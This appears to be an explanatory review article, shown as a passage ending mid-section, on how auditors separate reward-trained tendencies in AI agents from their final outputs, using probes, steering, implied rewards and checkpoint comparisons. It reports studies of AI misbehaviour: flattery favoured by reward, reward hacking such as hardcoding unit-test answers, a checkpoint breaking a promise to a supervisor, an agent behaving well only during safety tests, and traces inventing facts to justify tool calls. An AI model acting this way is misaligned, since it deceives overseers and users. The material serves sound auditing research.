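# Separating early reward-driven tendencies from final outputs when auditing AI agents

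## Trained tendencies, reasoning and final outputs

A language model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search or changing a setting, as well as writing text. Developers often train these agents by reward. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This can incline the model towards an action before it has reasoned about the particular case. An auditor (anyone who checks how an agent behaves and why) has to distinguish that inclination from the agent's final choice.

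Suppose a user types "play baby Shark" to an agent whose only tool is a function called set_volume. The correct reply is that the agent cannot play music, but an agent with a strong tendency to call tools may turn up the volume instead, because the tool and the request both concern audio. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, obtained both results from one small model, Qwen3-4B. Without intervention, it replied that it could not play the song. When the researchers altered its internal state to favour tool calls, it wrote a few lines of reasoning, including that the request was about music and not volume, but still set the volume to 100.

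The researchers in that experiment introduced the extra leaning themselves, so it isn't evidence of what reward training does. But agents also make the same mistake without such intervention. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for which every available tool was irrelevant. Leading commercial models still called a tool about 20% of the time on average, and open-source models did so 37.5% of the time.

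### Inside the agent

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector of numbers for it, called an activation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in which each vector holds 2,880 numbers. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

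Training sets the model's weights, which determine how each layer transforms its input. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reward training (reinforcement learning), the model instead produces its own attempts, and the update raises the probability of whatever the better-scoring attempts contained. If the score depends only on a correct final answer, a pointless tool call in a successful attempt gets the same reinforcement as the steps that mattered.

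Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses C for the input context, R for the trace the model writes between two markers, and A for the final answer. In the song case, C contains the user's request and the description of set_volume, R is the deliberation about what the tool can do, and A is either an apology or a call that sets the volume to 100.

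An agent produces many outputs in one long task. In Zeng and colleagues' formal description, the agent at step t receives a history of observations hₜ and selects an action aₜ, which is either a token of text or a tool call with a function name and arguments. The tool's result then joins the history, so a leaning at one step changes what the agent observes at the next.

### Tendency, output and considered choice

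A trained tendency is a disposition, created or strengthened by reward training, to favour some action. It is not necessarily a fault. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model first learned tool calls from examples. Reward training then raised its average from below one working call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy on a number puzzle also rose. A trained tendency also does not have to appear early.

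The final output is the answer, tool call or other action that the system produces. It is the easiest thing for an auditor to observe.

A considered choice is an output that the model reached through reasoning that could have changed it. The reasoning must therefore come before the output and feed into it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that act on visual input, calls this think-then-act. In the opposite order, decide-then-explain, the model emits its decision before any reasoning, so the explanation cannot influence the decision. The decision d follows p(d | observations, prompt, reasoning) under think-then-act and p(d | observations, prompt) under decide-then-explain.

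However, a reasoning trace can precede an output without affecting it, if the model would have given the same output after any trace it was at all likely to write. So the refusal to play the song is a considered choice only if some other plausible line of reasoning would have led to a different output. Philosophers set further conditions for calling something a decision, but this one can at least be tested.

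### Timing and origin

When a preference appears is a separate question from whether reward training produced it. Finding a preference before the agent's reasoning begins therefore does not show that it is a habit learned from reward training.

The question of timing requires comparing several points within one model's run, while the question of origin requires comparing the audited model with a reference model, the version from before the training under study, at the same point in a run. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied timing by reading each model at points from the end of the prompt to the end of the trace, without comparing it to an earlier version. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied origin by counting wrong tool calls before and after reward training, but they did not record when in a run the preference for the call arose. Together, the two questions give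 four combinations, and the song agent can illustrate each.

In the first case, reward training has caused an early preference. By the last token of the request, before any reasoning trace, the agent already favours calling set_volume, and its reference model does not. The nearest evidence is a test by Yin and colleagues that closely matches the song case. The user needs one tool, and the agent has only an irrelevant one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the wrong tool, or invented a better one, in 54.7% of these cases. This rose to 63.6% after reward training in which the model called tools without writing a reasoning trace. With no trace, the added leaning presumably took effect straight from the prompt. The model already made the error in more than half of the cases before this training, so the training can account for a net change of only about nine percentage points.

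An early preference can also come from the prompt alone. If the user writes "set the volume to 100, then play baby Shark", any competent model, including the reference model, will favour the call at once. Activations read at that point would show a strong preference for the call, as they would in an agent with a trained tendency. Supervised fine-tuning can produce early preferences too. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used labelled examples, without reward, to train a model to judge whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The model's verdict could be read from its activations at the prompt.

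Cues in the prompt can be less obvious than an instruction. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in a maze that an agent had to cross. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. If so, the key in the prompt triggered a tendency learned at some stage of training, but the experiment does not identify which stage.

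A trained tendency may appear only during reasoning, with the agent showing no leaning when the prompt ends. The agent first notes in its trace that there is no playback function. Then, out of a habit formed in reward training, it reasons that the tool must be there for a reason, so perhaps the user wants it. The reference model starts the same way but refuses without taking this second step. When Yin and colleagues repeated their reward training with the same data and reward function but required the model to reason before acting, the rate of wrong calls rose from 54.7% to 100%. This is consistent with a tendency that works through the trace but does not prove it, since a preference could have existed before the trace and survived it. The reasoning model also ended with a much higher task score (0.45 against 0.28), so it had learned more from the training overall. If the tendency does work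 through the trace, an auditor who reads only the activations before the reasoning will miss it.

Finally, a preference that appears late in the trace may not come from reward for that particular action. For example, if a user asks for the volume midway between last night's setting and this morning's, the model cannot favour a number until it has worked one out. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on graduate-level science questions, where the model's eventual answer became readable only gradually over the trace. On easier questions that mostly tested recall, the answer was readable almost from the start. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they tested, produces long traces because of reward training, but that is no reason to suppose the training favoured option B over option C on a chemistry question.

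### Four ways of measuring a preference

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the final output, from activations. To build one for the song agent, a researcher records activations at a fixed point in many runs, labels each run by whether the agent went on to call a tool, and fits the classifier to the labels. The simplest version computes p = σ(w·x), where x is the activation vector, w is a set of learned weights and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the unsteered song agent, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. A good score means that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may still not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*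 (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three failures in a maze where the model chose a direction blocked by a wall and, when asked, correctly reported that the wall was there.

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations can influence its output. The researcher computes the mean activations of runs that ended in a tool call and subtracts the mean activations of runs that did not. The researcher then adds a multiple α of this difference, v, to the activations h of a new run, giving h′ = h + αv. If behaviour changes, pushing along v can affect the output, but the model might never move that far without steering, as the song case illustrates.

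To get a forced answer, the researcher cuts the reasoning trace short and makes the model choose at once. Doing this at many points gives a curve of the model's preference over the trace and a commitment point, the earliest point after which the forced answer no longer changes. The method measures the choice the model would make if its reasoning stopped there, but stopping the reasoning can itself alter the behaviour. Mendi and Bent ran Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on the conversation task. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. The larger figure could reflect an early tendency to speak that reasoning suppresses, but it could equally reflect a different mode of operation that the model enters whenever it has no trace to write. Mendi and Bent warn against confusing the two.

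In resampling, the researcher lets the reasoning continue many times from one point in the trace and counts how the continuations end. If 60 of 100 end in a call to set_volume, the outcome was still uncertain at that point. Counting has an advantage over reading the probability of the final action directly. Arghal and colleagues note that this probability approaches 1 once the reasoning is complete, however uncertain the outcome was earlier. But resampling takes a lot of computation, which Boppana and colleagues call prohibitive for thorough work on very large models with long traces.

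All four methods provide evidence about timing or about what influences the output within a run. Researchers can use them to learn about a tendency's origin only if they also apply the same method to the reference model.

### Why the same output can hide a difference

Two agents could both reply that they cannot play a requested song, even if only one of them had a strong initial tendency to call the volume tool and overcame it through reasoning. A test that records only outputs would score them equally. If the operator then switched off reasoning to save money, or renamed the tool to audio_control, that agent could start changing users' volume.

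A milder case occurs in real training runs. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three versions of a model that were first trained on examples with few, a moderate number of, or many tool calls, and then given identical reward training. Their final accuracy with tools was similar, which hid other differences between them. The version trained on the fewest calls per example came to use tools on about 75% of problems, while the other two increasingly avoided them. The version that used tools often did about as well when they were removed, while the other two did better without them.

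The worry is greater when an agent's aims differ from its developers'. Arghal and colleagues point out that such an agent could behave well whenever doing so serves its goals, for instance during a safety test. Good outputs in tests would then be weak evidence about its outputs elsewhere.

Knowing where a leaning came from also helps in choosing a remedy. If the user's wording produced it, different wording may remove it. Yin and colleagues tried changing the wording for their reward-trained agent by adding an instruction not to use any tool it had not been given. When the agent had no tools, the rate at which it invented one fell from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses brought the rate down to 55.8%, but the agent's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

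## How reward training creates a tendency, and how to trace it to the training

Suppose a user shows a model a poem and asks for an opinion, and the model can either flatter the user or answer candidly. Reward training raises the probability of flattery from 0.2 to 0.6. Developers often produce changes like this with policy-gradient methods, where "policy" means the model considered as a rule for choosing outputs. The change builds up over many small updates. An auditor who has the model from both before and after training can, within limits, work backwards from the change to the reward.

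### One policy-gradient update

The model first samples an output y for a prompt x, and a scoring procedure gives that output a reward r(x, y). The score may come from a reward model that has learned to predict human preferences, from another AI acting as a judge, or from a program such as a unit test, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline, typically the average reward for that prompt, to get the advantage A. Finally, it changes the model's weights θ by

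Δθ = η · A · ∇θ ln πθ(y | x)

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, η sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇θ is the direction of weight change that raises ln πθ(y | x) fastest. The update makes an output more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below. The change is larger when the score is further from the baseline.

In the poem case, suppose the scorer gives flattery 0.68 and candour 0.50. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.536, so flattery has an advantage of +0.144 and candour one of −0.036. For simplicity, assume the model has one adjustable number per reply, converts the two numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and is trained with η = 1. If the model samples flattery, one update raises the probability of flattery from 0.20 to about 0.24. If it samples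 candour, the update makes candour slightly less likely, which raises the probability of flattery to about 0.202.

A real model has billions of weights and uses the same weights for every kind of prompt. An update on a poem can change how the model responds to a business plan, so reinforcing particular outputs can create a general tendency. If flattering replies happen to be longer, the update also reinforces length, just as it would reinforce a pointless tool call in a successful attempt.

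The reward enters this process only as a number that scales the update. The model doesn't receive it as input unless the developers put it in the text, and no scorer has to be running when a customer uses the model. The model also doesn't need an activation that represents reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right instead, a habit that can work without any representation of a score. So if an auditor searches a model's activations for reward and finds nothing, reward training could still have created the behaviour.

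### The reward implied by two versions of a model

Standard training on human feedback also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. Wang and colleagues give the objective as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the trained model's outputs and equals zero only when the two models' output probabilities match. The constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

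The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form. For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all outputs of

π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore have the same value, c, for every output:

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = c

Solving for π(y) gives

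π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this link between policies and rewards to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, relies on the fact that the formula also works in reverse. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, anyone who knows the optimal policy can rearrange it to recover the reward:

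r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two replies to that prompt. The remaining term, β ln(π / π_ref), gives the implied reward up to a constant.

If β = 0.1 for the poem, the rise in flattery from 0.2 to 0.6 gives 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11, and the fall in candour from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about −0.07. The implied reward is therefore 0.1 × ln 6, or about 0.18, higher for flattery than for candour. This matches the difference between the scores of 0.68 and 0.50, which the auditor never saw.

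Comparing rates before and after training can also correct a first impression. If a model flattered 60% of the time both before and after, the implied difference would be zero, so this training would not have caused the model's strong leaning towards flattery. If flattery instead rose from 0.1% to 0.6% of replies, the implied difference would again be about 0.18, although a test of 300 conversations might turn up only one or two cases.

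The calculation needs the reference model, which outside auditors often lack. If that model had already gone through reward training, the result covers only the latest stage. The calculation also needs the value of β, because the result depends on it. With β = 0.01, the same change in behaviour would imply a difference of only 0.018. If the developers used no penalty, the formula doesn't apply.

The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimum. After the single update that raised flattery to 0.24, the formula would have given a difference of about 0.02 instead of 0.18. Real training runs stop before the optimum, and they cannot reinforce outputs the model never sampled. The derivation in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) further assumes that the reward model and the reference model stay fixed, but developers may revise the reward model partway through training.

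The implied reward combines everything the training rewarded, so the 0.18 could be a reward for flattery, length, a warm tone or all of these. It also estimates what the scorer rewarded, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed scorer can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) tested the log ratio as a guide to good reasoning. At each paragraph break in a maths solution, a model wrote four candidate continuations, and the search kept the one with the highest ln π − ln π_ref. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, average accuracy over three models was 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for random choice. The log ratio did not beat random choice on any of the three. On an easier set, GSM8K, it did slightly better than random choice (92.8% against 90.7%).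 These results are a reason not to treat the implied reward as a measure of quality, but it can still indicate what the training changed.

### Comparing checkpoints

An auditor can also skip the formula and run the same test on checkpoints, which are versions of the model that the developers saved during training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, with a task close to the poem case. The model read a scene where someone asks a speaker how their cake tasted, and was given the speaker's private rating of one to five stars. It then picked one of eight replies, such as saying the cake was "not amazing".

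To interpret the choices, the researchers fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people:

P(reply) ∝ exp(α · [w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · presentation])

"Information" is how well the reply conveys the true rating, and "kindness" is how good the listener would feel about the rating they infer. "Presentation" is how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe the trade-off, and α describes how strictly the choices follow it. The researchers fitted the formula at evenly spaced checkpoints in eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback data and two algorithms (DPO and the policy-gradient method PPO).

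The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, so an auditor who had only late checkpoints would miss most of the change. The feedback data had roughly the expected effects. Models gave more weight to information when the data emphasised truthfulness and following instructions, and more to kindness when it emphasised harmlessness. But the starting model seemed to matter more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave more weight to information than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under both datasets and both algorithms, and the two did not converge when trained on the same data. Someone who tested only the finished Qwen model could easily attribute its candour to the feedback when much of it was present before that training began.

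These runs were short, with one pass through the data. Every run also began with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which may have made the runs more alike. The reward model for PPO had learned from parts of the same two datasets, so the small difference between the algorithms isn't very informative. The fitted weights summarise the model's choices, but they don't show that it computes anything like the formula internally.

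### Is an estimate of success a preference?

Some researchers look for signs of reward in a model's activations. Xu and colleagues studied state value, V(s), the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from a partial text s. They trained a small two-layer network to predict this from the activations at one layer. Training pushed each prediction towards the next step's prediction and the last one towards the actual result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

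The researchers then removed the inputs to which the network gave the least weight. The predictions stayed about as good with fewer than 1% of the inputs left. Xu and colleagues call the remaining inputs "value neurons", each neuron being one number in the activation vector. Before the model began its response, predictions of success from these neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. This result is modest because the length of the question alone gave 0.62, and the researchers reported the neurons' score at whichever degree of pruning worked best. At the end of the response, AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

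A second group, "dopamine neurons", predicts how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next. This change is the prediction error, δ = γV(new) − V(old), where V is the chance of success and γ is a constant very close to 1. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, δ is about 0.5. The researchers estimated each V by having the model finish the solution several times from that point. Across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the predicted and estimated changes averaged only 0.28, even with small changes excluded. Still, when the search used these predictions to choose among four candidate steps, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

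In a Qwen model trained with rewards on maths, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They note that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and that probes trained on different attempts might select different neurons.

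Even if the neurons do track expected success, that isn't yet a preference. Xu and colleagues motivate their search with an equation for an idealised policy:

ln π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and τ is a constant that controls how random the choice is. V(s) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the policy favours, just as β ln Z dropped out of the comparison between flattery and candour above. An auditor could take a low V as a sign that the song agent is likely to fail, but could not tell from it whether the agent is leaning towards an apology or a change of volume.

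These estimates would amount to a preference only if they differed between the available actions and the agent's choice followed the difference. A researcher could test this by raising the estimate for one action and checking whether the model then chooses that action more often. Xu and colleagues suggest targeted steering as a next step. Their zeroing experiment shows that the model relied on these neurons to solve maths problems. Their search experiment doesn't show that the model uses the predictions to choose, because the researchers' procedure chose the step.

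The neurons also do not seem to come from reward training. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on Qwen-2.5-7B and on two reward-trained models derived from it, then compared the top 1% of neurons from each. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The original model's overlap with the two derived models was 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 by chance. So even if a preference did depend on these neurons, an auditor could not infer from their presence that reward training had created it.

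### Do trained models pursue reward?

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts a model to raise its expected reward, but the resulting model may or may not seek reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that such models would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. An update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a pizza and got there by thinking about pizza, the update strengthens those thoughts. It can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent had them. Turner reasoned that agents would know nothing about reward early in training, so they would develop other motives first.

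He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which reinforce sampled actions and do not plan with a learned model of the environment.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The disagreement is partly about scope. An agent that predicts the reward of each option and picks the highest does pursue reward, but the 2023 note excludes such agents from Turner's claim.

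Language models raise a more serious problem for the original argument because they learn about reward in pretraining. They can already reason about it when reward training begins, and updates can strengthen that reasoning. Turner accepts this in a later defence on his website, TurnTrout, and withdraws that part of his argument. He now also considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because pretraining text often portrays AI systems as reward-seekers and models may imitate that stereotype. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason. A single goal that applies in every context might be reinforced in more situations than a specialised habit would.

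Turner still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce a reward optimiser. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model, gradually nudged towards modifying its own reward function, did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also distinguishes reward optimisation from most of what researchers call reward hacking. A model that hardcodes the answers to unit tests has found an unintended way to pass them, but it is not necessarily trying to maximise its score. The Anthropic experiment covers only tampering with the reward. Turner acknowledges that a model might also choose ordinary actions because they maximise reward, and that it is hard to test why a model acted as it did.

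Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test for something close to this. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores outputs. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. If each copy's code then matches the grader's preferred style, the model is giving the grader's preferences more weight than the users'.

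The researchers repeated this on four checkpoints from a reward-training run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described conflicts among those other parties, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints, which makes it less likely that the later models were simply responding more strongly to the documents in general.

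They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then giving it a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Because the early checkpoint is the reference model, the late checkpoint's wider gap is evidence that this sensitivity grew during reward training. Using the same method, they also found greater sensitivity in models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards.

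This is some of the best available evidence on the question, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The fine-tuning might also have changed more than the targeted beliefs. The later checkpoints might simply have absorbed the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues found that this did not adequately explain the results.

The study does not refute Turner's prediction. His criterion requires a model to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, and to try to influence the reward signal. In the honesty test, breaking the promise completed the task, so the model never had to choose between reward and completing the task. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that seek the grader's approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The results do count against the stronger view that reward only shapes habits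 and that a trained model's beliefs about grading do not affect its behavior.

Reading the model's reasoning does not settle the matter either. Turner notes that "to get higher reward, I should do X" could express a real goal, or it could be loose wording for doing well or a phrase picked up from pretraining text. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI. By the end of capabilities-focused reward training, some reasoning about tests and grading had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

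Interventions on activations can provide more direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the difference between the model's representations of more and less hackable environments grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore influencing what the model did, although reward training can also create a tendency without a representation of the grader.

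## Reading a choice from activations, and when the reading is mistaken

To check whether an agent favours an action before it reasons, an auditor can train a probe on activations from the end of the prompt. If the probe predicts the agent's final output, it may be detecting an early choice. It might instead be detecting a fact about the request, such as whether any tool suits it, or a trace of the next word the model will write.

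### Training and testing a probe

Each training example for the song agent's probe pairs an activation vector x with a label y, which is 1 if the agent went on to call a tool and 0 if it didn't. The label records what the agent did, whether or not it was the right choice.

The simple probe described earlier is a logistic probe. It gives a tool call the probability

ŷ = σ(w·x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

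Training adjusts the weights w to reduce the average, over all the runs, of

−[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

For a run that ended in a tool call, this penalty is 0.11 if the probe gave the call a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on the weights.

A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. It uses the same difference between mean activations as steering does:

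w = μ_tool − μ_no tool

The score for a new run is the cosine of the angle between its activation and w:

s = (x·w) / (|x| |w|)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and runs with a tool call averaged (3, 1) while the others averaged (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1). A new run at (2.5, 1) scores 0.66 and one at (1, 2.5) scores −0.08, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to end in a tool call. AUROC depends only on such rankings.

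The probe has to be scored on runs it wasn't trained on, because activation vectors are long enough for a probe to memorise its training examples. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained four probes of increasing size to predict a model's answer to a puzzle from its activations before any reasoning. As probe size increased, accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, close to chance.

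The choice of layer can also make a probe look better than it is. A researcher who tries ten layers and reports the one that does best on the test data has selected partly for luck. Choosing the layer using only the training data avoids this.

### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained logistic probes on two models that reason before they act, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and position, starting just before the first reasoning token.

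Their requests came from two benchmarks. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model calls a tool, asks for missing information or admits that it can't help. The other combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that a supplied tool can handle and one with requests for which no supplied tool is relevant. The benchmarks are not fully independent, since Ross and colleagues built *When2Call* from BFCL requests.

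The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 before the first reasoning token for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end in over 80% of runs.

The researchers attribute the dip to uncertainty that reasoning introduces, but it could also come from where the probe is applied. The position just before reasoning is the same point in the prompt format in every run, whereas a position 5% of the way into the trace falls on a different word each time, so the probe has to find the signal among information about that word. The model can still draw on activations from earlier tokens when it computes later ones. A drop in AUROC at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model's leaning has temporarily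 disappeared.

To test whether the early signal influences behaviour, the researchers steered each model with the difference between its mean activations before reasoning. They used 100 new requests for each direction, and changed the model's action in the following share of cases at the greatest strength they tried:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
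| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered the models with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This vector changed no actions in any model or benchmark, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction does not explain the effect.

However, the researchers computed the vector from activations before reasoning, then applied it while the model read the prompt and wrote every later token. The results show that this direction can influence the action at some point in the run, but not that the model's state before reasoning fixed the outcome. The same issue affects the finding that Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on than off, because a long trace also gives the vector many more tokens to act on.

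Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared the steered traces with the originals. They gave the same classification to 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the trace contained facts, default values or user intentions that were made up to justify the call. The other five traces mentioned a problem, such as an unsuitable tool, and then dismissed it, as in the song case.

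Steering to suppress a tool call more often produced long, hesitant reasoning. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched immediately. The steered model wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and then asked the user for more details. When a user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered trace was more than three times as long but ended in the same call.

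Esakkiraja and colleagues describe these traces as rationalising the change, which is a natural reading of the invented facts. But the vector was present while the model wrote the trace, so the words may have helped to change the action. For example, the worry about the missing state may have stopped the salon search. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their classifications. The experiment does not show how often an unsteered model rationalises a leaning of its own.

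### Would the prompt alone predict the label?

Before a model writes anything, its activations depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so anything a probe finds there is in principle predictable from the prompt. An auditor has to determine whether the model has already worked out what to do or the probe is detecting features of the request that correlate with one action.

A text-only baseline helps test whether a probe's accuracy reflects information inside the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version, called TF-IDF, which turns each prompt into word counts, gives more weight to rare words, and fits a logistic classifier to the results. A logistic probe fits the same kind of classifier to activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence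 of information inside the model only if it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common label.

The baseline can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone were enough to detect toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes for flattering responses with a classifier given only the responses' text. The text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes for a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model.

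The tool-call benchmarks contain several cues that might reveal the correct action. In When2Call, people wrote the requests for which a tool call is correct, while the language model Mixtral wrote or rewrote the rest, so a classifier might learn to recognise Mixtral's style. Of the 3,652 test items, 258 offer no tool at all. Ross and colleagues point out that in BFCL's irrelevant-tool requests, the tools often have little to do with the question. The probe's label is the model's own action rather than the correct one, but the two will match in many runs, so these cues could still help the probe.

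Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much of their AUROC text cues alone could explain. A baseline using word counts might do badly, since whether a tool fits depends on how the request relates to the tool's description. But a probe that beat this baseline could still be detecting the fit between request and description rather than the model's choice.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can accurately predict whether a model needs a tool even when the model's choices don't match that need. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models often called tools they didn't need. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models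 can solve unaided. An auditor who took the probe's output for the agent's intention would have expected far fewer calls.

The informative runs are the ones where the agent acted against the facts, for example by calling set_volume when a user asked for a song. The probe is tracking something closer to a choice if it predicts the call in those runs too, and whether the tool fits if it predicts an apology.

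Research on refusals offers some independent support for early choices. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), probes could barely predict whether a model would refuse a request until near the end of the prompt, where their scores rose sharply. That could mean the model settles on an outcome as it finishes processing the prompt, or that the last few tokens collect information from the rest of the prompt. In the same paper, turning on visible reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

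### Answers that come before their explanation

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for early answers to yes-or-no questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, all trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. The questions were whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a social action was acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement fitted a set of clues about the order of objects.

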